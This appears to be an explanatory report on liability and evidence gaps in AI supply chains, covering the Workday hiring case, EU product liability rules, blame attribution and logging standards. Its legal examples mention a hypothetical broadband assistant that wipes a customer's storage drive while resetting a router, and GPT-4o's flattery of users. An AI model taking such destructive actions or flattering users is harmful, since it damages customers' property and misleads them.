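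In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to allow a class action, arguing that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, according to Duane Morris. On 10 November Workday opposed the class and asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that, for the overwhelming majority of the group, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

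That last argument is weaker than it looks. Most employers reject or ignore most applicants, so a biased tool could change many decisions without changing what a typical applicant experiences. Measuring the effect would require comparing rejection rates by age at employers with and without the features. Workday's stronger point is that the plaintiffs have to prove their case and so far lack the data, which is partly their own lawyers' fault and partly the result of Workday's contracts and privilege. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

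### How employer and vendor can each appear compliant

Even if the applicants obtained the missing data, they might not find a company that had visibly broken a rule. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes a hiring system in which a parser reads CVs, an algorithm ranks them and the employer sets a cut-off. Each part can look fair by itself while the combination discriminates.

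They explain this mainly by different definitions of fairness. The parser's maker may simply ignore applicants' sex and race, and the ranking algorithm's maker may aim for equal selection rates. The employer may apply the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. But the parts can fail together even if everyone uses the four-fifths rule, because small disadvantages multiply. These numbers are invented:

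| Step | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 95% | 85% | 89% |
| Ranking | 60% | 52% | 87% |
| Employer's cut-off | 50% | 44% | 88% |
| All steps | 28.5% | 19.4% | 68% |

Every step passes, but the process as a whole clearly fails. Both vendors could provide honest certificates, and the employer could honestly report that its cut-off met the rule.

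Sharma and Molamohammadi call the problem of testing such a system "evaluation convolution", and the problem of finding which part caused the bias "attribution convolution". They add that the party with the legal duty to fix the problem may not be the one able to do so. An employer cannot rewrite a vendor's algorithm, and a vendor cannot change the employer's cut-off. New York City's law on automated hiring tools puts every duty on the employer, while vendors can cite trade secrets to refuse to take part in an audit. The paper cites research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required audit reports.

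The paper reviews research and regulation and does not test any hiring system. It also goes too far in claiming that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. In the example, an employer that records applicants' sex needs only the number of men and women at the beginning and the end to detect the problem. To locate it, the companies would have to share three pairs of percentages. That becomes much harder if the vendors have since updated their software and nobody recorded the versions, which is why the paper recommends logging the version and the cut-off behind every decision.

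When the cause cannot be shown, disparate-impact law works fairly well if applicants can sue over the whole hiring process, but badly if each defendant can insist on being judged only on its own step. Workday told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If a court accepts that, employers will be responsible for software they cannot inspect.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

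Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, deals with missing evidence more directly. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 law it replaces. The Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

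Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Liability does not depend on carelessness, so Air Canada's possible defence that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly would not by itself defeat a claim.

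Suppose the broadband company also sells in Ireland, under its own brand, and its assistant can reset customers' routers. One night, while fixing a slow connection, the assistant sends a command that wipes a storage drive plugged into the router. A customer loses ten years of family photographs and pays €2,000 to recover some of them.

She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the transcript of the chat, the time the files disappeared and the recovery firm's bill. She does not have to explain how the assistant works.

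She can then ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and take account of trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters if it is a trace several thousand lines long. The company can ask for relevant evidence from her in return.

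After that, the Directive allows the court to presume certain things:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
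| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

If the log shows a command to erase the drive, the malfunction is obvious and the customer probably needs nothing else. The last row helps in a harder case. Suppose the files became unreadable two days after the reset, and the company says that the drive was old. The customer finds 30 other people who lost files soon after the same kind of reset. She still can't show how a reset would damage a file, but the link is now likely. The court may decide that the software is so complex that further proof would be excessively difficult, and it would then presume the link.

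The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a record showing that the drive had been reporting errors for a month before the reset. If nobody can explain what happened, the company loses, whereas without the presumption the customer would.

This resembles Rivers's inference about the bereavement fare but goes further. Rivers assumed that Air Canada had evidence and was holding it back. Under the last row of the table, a company may lose even if it has disclosed everything it has.

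### Several companies and one bill

The customer may have more than one defendant. The integrator made the assistant. The broadband company presented itself as the manufacturer by selling the assistant under its own name, so the Directive treats it as one. The model provider made a component, and is also liable if that component was defective and made the whole product defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, so the customer can collect the full €2,000 from the broadband company without working out anyone's share.

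A company that has paid the injured person can then seek recourse, which means reclaiming money from the other companies under national law. The disclosure rules and presumptions are meant to help the injured person, so a company seeking recourse generally has to prove its case in the ordinary way. The companies therefore have to address the cause, which the customer could avoid, but they hold at least some of the records.

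Each company has a defence that depends on those records. A component maker escapes liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from its maker's instructions. The model provider might argue that the integrator's system prompt told the assistant to clear connected devices, but it could show this only if it had kept the requests or the integrator disclosed the prompt. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control. A company that issued a faulty update like OpenAI's in April 2025 would be liable if the update caused a kind of damage the rules cover.

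A contract can reduce what companies owe one another, but not what they owe the injured person. If the integrator agreed to standard terms that cap the provider's liability at €100, it might pay the injured person €2,000 and recover only €100, even with perfect evidence that the model was at fault. The Directive also lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a very small or small software company whose component it used, which protects start-ups and leaves the cost with the larger firm.

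Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The deadline matters because an individual generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. If Ireland were late, the photographer's lawyers would have to argue from existing Irish law, which the court would interpret in line with the Directive as far as it could. They could rely on the Directive directly against a state-owned company.

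### Would the Directive have helped Moffatt or Mobley?

The Directive would have helped neither Moffatt nor Mobley, even if both had lived in the EU and used products sold after the deadline. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and for loss of data they do not use professionally. Moffatt's loss on two plane tickets was pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without any injury or damage, and Mobley alleges discrimination. The Directive's preamble lists both as harms that do not by themselves trigger liability. The £8 missing from the broadband refund is also pure economic loss, so the Directive would not cover it.

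The new EU rules could apply more readily if a later model flattered users as GPT-4o did and made somebody medically ill. The claimant would still have to convince a court that a defect in the product caused the illness, and companies will argue that a chatbot's words are information, which the rules' preamble excludes from the definition of a product.

EU equality law also helps people in Mobley's position. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. In 2012, in a case brought by an applicant named Galina Meister, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court can consider an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one factor. These rules were written for employers, and how far they reach vendors is less clear. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have added disclosure and a presumption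 of causation to fault-based claims, which could have included discrimination claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old European law into effect, still applies in the United Kingdom. Claimants have to prove the defect and the causal link without any of the new presumptions. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is uncertain whether software that comes without a device is covered. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has been reviewing how the Act applies to digital products and AI, and put forward its proposal in October 2026. Until Parliament changes the law, a British customer who loses her photographs is in a weaker position than an Irish customer covered by the new EU rules.

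### Is it fair to the integrator?

An integrator could reasonably object that the EU's presumptions punish it for something it cannot control. It did not train the model, and it may not learn that the provider has changed its servers. If a customer shows that a defect is likely and hard to prove, the integrator has to rebut the presumption with evidence that only the provider holds. The presumption in the first row of the table is less of a worry because it applies only when a company fails to disclose evidence at its disposal, but the one in the last row has no such limit.

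The usual reply is that the integrator can use clauses in its contract with the provider to secure the evidence and help in defending a claim. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend similar clauses for hiring software, including one that decides in advance who pays when harm comes from an interaction between parts. The injured person cannot negotiate such clauses, since she never chose the model provider and may not know its name. She can, however, sue the provider as the maker of a component, and the court can then order it to disclose its records.

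The reply is weak for a small software firm that has to accept the provider's standard terms, because the firm may end up carrying the provider's risk and the liability cap in those terms will stop it from passing the cost back. This is a reason to give small integrators better rights of recourse against large providers, but it isn't a good reason to make the customer bear the loss, since the customer has even less evidence and less money.

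Contracts can also make evidence harder to reach, as Workday's did. A company that only has to produce what it can lawfully obtain has a reason to limit what it can obtain, and Favro's advice shows that lawyers have noticed. The EU's disclosure rule creates a similar incentive, because a company that never kept records has none to disclose. The presumption for excessively difficult cases counters this incentive, because an integrator that kept no records also lacks the evidence to prove that its product was not at fault.

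## Why the gaps persist, and what sharing more information would achieve

A court can order a company to hand over a record only if somebody made one. Information is also missing in an AI supply chain for other reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

| Why a party lacks the information | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody withholds it | A vendor's prompts, Workday's bias tests | Showing it in confidence to a customer, auditor or regulator |
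| Privacy rules stop a company from keeping or reading it | Requests under a zero-retention contract | Records that the customer or user keeps |
| Nobody records it | The version of the search index behind an answer | Logging, switched on before the failure |
| It exists only when the parts run together | The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning | A joint test |

Withheld information is the easiest to obtain, because somebody already has it. Its owner can usually show it to a customer or auditor who has promised confidentiality without revealing it to rivals or attackers, and a large customer can make such access a condition of buying.

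Privacy is a harder problem, because the company running the system may have agreed to delete the text that would explain a fault. If it has deleted the text, requiring disclosure achieves nothing. It is more useful to leave the records with the people whose privacy is at stake, as Claude Code did with the transcripts that Stella Laurenzo's team audited.

Logging is an inexpensive way to record facts that would otherwise go unwritten, but it helps only with failures that happen after it begins. Hopkins and colleagues, in their stakeholder analysis, trace part of the problem to the way the industry grew, with little shared planning and often little documentation of who depends on whom. Regulation can also give companies a reason not to monitor closely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator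 can use against a company, while minimal monitoring lets the company plausibly claim that it did not know. If a bank discovers bias through monitoring that the UK's financial regulator requires, it may also have documented breaches of the EU AI Act and data protection law. A duty to keep logs therefore works better if missing logs put the company at a legal disadvantage, as they can under the EU's new product liability rules.

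The remaining facts exist only once the components are combined. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a blended soup. A model that one company trained and another tuned no longer has separable parts. Different sets of parts could have produced the same behaviour, so an investigator cannot reliably work backwards from the behaviour to the parts. Even if every company disclosed everything it knew, a fault of this kind could stay hidden until somebody ran the combined system, because none of the companies knows about it.

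### Two safe changes that fail together

This example and its numbers are invented. The broadband assistant gives a wrong answer about refunds in 1% of conversations. The model provider is about to replace the model, and the integrator is about to shorten its system prompt.

When the customer asks about a refund, the old model looks up her line in the outage records even without an instruction to do so. The new model does it only when instructed. The old prompt contains that instruction, but the integrator deletes it because the old model behaves the same way without it.

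| Wrong refund answers | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 1% |
| New model | 1% | 20% |

The provider tests the new model with prompts like the old one, the integrator tests the new prompt on the old model, and neither finds a change. Both updates go live in the same week. The assistant now accepts the customer's claim about how long the fault lasted, and a fifth of its refund answers are wrong. Only a test of the new model with the new prompt would have shown this.

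Each company can then defend itself truthfully. The provider can show that its new model caused no extra errors with the old prompt, and the integrator can show that its new prompt caused none with the old model. Undoing either change would bring the error rate back to 1%, so if we judge each company by what would have happened without its change, each is responsible for the whole 19-point rise, or 38 points between them. If we judge each change by its effect alone, neither company is responsible for any of the rise.

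The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each change's contribution over the possible orders of the changes. Here, the first change adds nothing and the second adds 19 points, whether the model or the prompt changes first.

Model's share = ½ × [(1 − 1) + (20 − 1)] = 9.5 points

Prompt's share = ½ × [(1 − 1) + (20 − 1)] = 9.5 points

The equal shares are a convention, not a measurement of blame. They are equal because the rule depends only on the error rates, which are symmetrical here, and not on how careful anybody was. If the provider had warned its customers that the new model needed explicit instructions to use tools, most people would put more than half the blame on the integrator.

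The calculation also needs all four error rates, but the assistant's logs contain only two, the 1% before that week and the 20% after it. Those two figures fit a bad model, a bad prompt or a bad combination equally well. A hundred test conversations for each missing combination would be enough to measure the other two rates, since one error in a hundred is hard to confuse with twenty. But the integrator can't measure both if the provider retires the old model on the day the new one arrives.

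### Explanations passed down the chain

Companies that cannot test together might instead explain their own parts to each other. Hopkins, Cen and their co-authors examined how well this works for a hiring tool. An employer has to explain a decision about an applicant, but outside services have already processed the CV and reference letters with models the employer cannot examine. Each supplier therefore explains its own model, and the employer combines these explanations with one of its own model.

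The explanations are of a common type called local linear explanations. Software repeatedly makes small changes to the applicant's details, records how the score moves, and fits a straight-line approximation that gives each detail a weight. To combine the explanations, the employer multiplies the weights along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra year of experience raises the CV service's score by 2 points, and that each of those points raises the hiring score by 3. The extra year then raises the hiring score by 6 points. If both estimates are 10% too high, the employer gets 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high.

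Hopkins and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error for a single line of *d* companies, assuming that each company's estimate contains independent random error:

expected squared error at the end ≤ a^(d−1) × the furthest supplier's error + b × (1 + a + … + a^(d−2))

The constants a and b depend on how noisy the estimates are, how many numbers each company passes on and how sensitive the models are to their inputs. If a is 2, a chain of five companies can multiply the furthest supplier's error by 16 and add 15b. Hopkins and colleagues say the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain, but the formula implies this only when a is greater than 1.

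They also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data, varying the length of the chain and the number of suppliers feeding each company. In each of 50 trials, they compared the combined explanation with one computed by querying the whole system directly, using 100 inputs. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains grew longer or wider. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about herself to reverse the decision.

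These networks were not used for real hiring, and Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the training conditions may not be realistic, so the size of the effect in a real product is unknown. The mechanism should still apply, because errors multiply in the same way whatever the models are used for. An employer could avoid the problem by querying its suppliers' models directly, but it may need hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation, which could raise its API costs by orders of magnitude.

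An explanation picks up error whenever somebody estimates or combines information, but an exact copy of a log does not. Hopkins and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they conclude that passing any kind of information along a chain needs care. A supplier that can share either its records or its own account of them should share the records.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a program, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum that such a list should contain. The entries include who made each model, which earlier model it came from, what kinds of training it had, a checksum of the weights and how data moves between components. If Cursor had published such a list, customers could have seen that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. But the guidance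 has no entry for system prompts. Under the guidance, whoever compiles the list marks a model's version number as unknown if its maker has not supplied one.

The guidance is voluntary, and few companies produce such lists. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, competing formats and the work of updating lists by hand. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) now advises organisations to request lists for all the software they buy, including AI and software they use over the internet.

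In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much a list could contain today by running an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, all with more than 100 downloads. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every list identified the model and 73% gave a licence, but only 39% named a dataset. The part covering topics such as limitations, safety risks and evaluation was on average less than 20% complete.

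The generator probably accounts for part of the low score. Two of its entries, for compliance with standards and for the model's degree of autonomy, were empty in every list, and 97,940 separate oversights are an unlikely explanation. The score also measures only whether an entry exists, not whether it is true.

A more basic objection is that even a complete and accurate list describes parts, while many faults are in how those parts behave. Such a list would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery or Anthropic's misrouted requests. In the constructed example, it would show a new model and nothing alarming. It would still give the date of the change, which is where the integrator would want to start looking.

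### Notice of changes

British financial regulation already requires something close to notice of changes. Under a rule that Reed and colleagues describe, a firm that outsources IT work must make sure its supplier discloses any development that may have a material effect on the service, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. The rule binds the bank, but suppliers that wanted banks as customers wrote special contract terms to match it.

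A requirement to announce "material" changes depends on suppliers recognizing which changes are material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, and Anthropic regarded the load-balancing change that worsened its routing fault as routine. In the constructed example, each company's own test shows no effect. None of these companies would have thought a notice necessary. If suppliers had to announce every change, customers might receive dozens of notices a week and stop reading them.

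Software could read the notices instead. For each one, the integrator's system could run its standard test questions on the new model with whatever prompt the integrator was about to release, which would have caught the fault in the example. This requires the provider to send the notice early and keep both versions of the model available for a few weeks. Reed and colleagues expect providers to resist promising how autonomous systems will perform, because the systems are so unpredictable. A promise to announce changes should be easier to get, since a provider can keep it without predicting performance.

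### Shared trace formats

If each company keeps its own trace in its own format, somebody has to match the traces by hand after a failure. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has been extending them to language models since 2024. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes the extended format, which has separate fields for the model an application requested and the model that answered. An integrator can therefore see when the version changes, even if it keeps requesting the model by the same name. The format also lets an agent and another company's tool share an identifier, which joins their records into one trace. The broadband integrator could then match its trace with the contractor's log of the outage query.

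Some monitoring products already support the format, but in May 2026 it was still officially in development and its field names could change. Greptime sells a database for storing such traces, so it benefits if the format spreads.

By default, the format omits the text of prompts and answers, which investigators need most. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* lists privacy and data volume among the reasons, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes the system prompt an opt-in field. An integrator that keeps the default settings will therefore have traces without the inputs that mattered most for finding the decisive step in the TraceElephant experiment.

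For systems that produce a lot of data or handle sensitive data, the format's specification recommends storing the text separately, with its own access rules and deletion dates, and putting only a link in the trace. The integrator could then share the trace with a contractor and open the text of one conversation if a customer complained. But a common format does not require anyone to share, and the field for the answering model contains whatever the server reports, so a dishonest reseller can put any name there.

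### Auditors with confidential access

Neumann and Singh suggest selective transparency and controlled disclosure, because publishing safety instructions could help attackers get around them. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that controlled disclosure can work, but also that the company being reviewed can limit what the auditor sees and publishes.

METR examined one company at a time. To investigate faults that arise between companies, an auditor would need the trust of several of them. In the constructed example, such an auditor could take the provider's unreleased model and the integrator's secret prompt, run all four combinations, and give both companies the four error rates without revealing either company's secret to the other.

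Competent auditors may be hard to find. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to analyse risks across a whole sector and think it probably exists only at the major AI providers. They suggest that regulation might require the providers to do this analysis themselves. The providers would probably do it competently, but the public would again rely on companies' assessments of their own products. Microsoft, which sells AI services, helped to fund the research.

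### Testing the whole system

Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow data through every component and to repeat their tests as the configuration changes. The strongest practical objection is the number of combinations, since ten components with two versions each can form 1,024 different systems.

Software testers often run only enough configurations to cover every pair of versions from different components. With ten components, six well-chosen configurations are enough. This method would catch the broadband fault, though the testers would then have to work out which pair in the failing configuration was responsible. It could miss a fault that needs three particular versions at once.

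Agents are harder to test because they may choose their tools while they work, so a system may use a different search service the day after an auditor approves it. Neumann and Singh add that when several agents work together, their choices can influence each other, so testing one path through the system is not enough. An integrator can make testing more manageable by restricting its agents to a fixed list of tools, but this also makes them less capable.

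### Dividing responsibility when the cause is unclear

Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible to its regulator, but would also hold each supplier to account according to its "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The UK has taken a step in this direction for finance. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must themselves meet duties such as annual self-assessments and scenario tests.

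In the constructed example, contribution does not show which company is more responsible, because the fault needed both changes. Each company controlled only its own change. Knowledge makes the provider more responsible if it knew that the new model needed explicit instructions and did not tell anybody. Preventive capacity makes the integrator more responsible, because it could have tested the new model with the new prompt. If the provider gave no notice or had already withdrawn the old model, the provider bears more of the responsibility.

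Much of this depends on evidence scattered across the supply chain, and a regulator that cannot establish what happened cannot measure anyone's contribution. Treating knowledge as a ground for responsibility also rewards a company that avoided finding out, an incentive Reed and colleagues themselves describe. Holding a supplier responsible for what a careful one would have discovered, as well as for what it actually knew, would remove much of that reward.

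Preventive capacity is the most useful of the criteria because a regulator can assess it before anything fails. The regulator can ask who is able to test a change, warn the others or switch the system off, and can require contracts to record the answers. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that if this approach were extended to suppliers that sell worldwide, each country's regulators would apply their own rules to the same provider, and those rules could conflict.

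### The case against seeing everything

Giving every party a full view would close many gaps, but each extra copy of a trace could leak, and customers would lose privacy even if none leaked. The broadband customer might mention her illness to explain why a working connection mattered. She has no reason to expect the model provider, the gateway operator and the database contractor to keep copies of what she told her broadband company.

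The records would also be too large for people to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, each with ten model calls of 8,000 input tokens. One conversation then produces 80,000 tokens, or roughly 60,000 words, although much of the text repeats from call to call. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take four hours. A model could read the day's 1.6 billion tokens for $8,000, at $5 per million, but the trace-reading experiments suggest that it would often identify the wrong step as the cause of a failure.

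Most of these problems come from sharing and reading the records. Keeping them causes fewer problems, but a store of complete conversations is a target for attackers and needs strict access rules and a deletion date. The integrator could keep full traces for a few months, since a customer may not notice a wrong refund until her next bill. It could routinely give the broadband company only the times and version numbers, and open the record of a conversation when the customer complains and agrees to let somebody read it.
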